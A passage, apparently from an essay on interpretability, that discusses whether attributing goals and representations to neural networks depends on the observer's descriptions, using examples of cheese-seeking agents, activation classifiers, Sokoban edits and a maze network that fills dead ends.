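They consider the problem of detail more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after this piece, any piece, or relief from hunger. An experimenter can test some of these by swapping the cheese, but there is always a finer distinction to draw. Looking inside the system doesn't avoid the problem. Xu and Rivera, for example, trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from activations, using networks trained with sparse rewards as the examples. The classifiers' results therefore depend on the researchers' view of what counts as an example.

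Defenders of measurement can answer that the observer chooses what to ask but doesn't determine the result. Experimenters may disagree about whether to describe a Sokoban goal as a square on the grid, but their descriptions don't affect whether a box reaches square B after the edit. The objection is stronger when two descriptions predict the same results in every test anyone has run, as "this piece of cheese" and "any cheese" do in a maze with one piece.

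Geiger and colleagues hold that a part of a network represents something because of its causal role, which experiments can establish. But they acknowledge that a network that makes mistakes can be described in more than one way. For example, the maze network that fills dead ends fails from some starting squares. One could call its method a flawed version of dead-end filling or a perfect implementation of a slightly different algorithm. The first description is simpler and may predict the network's behavior better in new mazes, while the second fits the known cases exactly.
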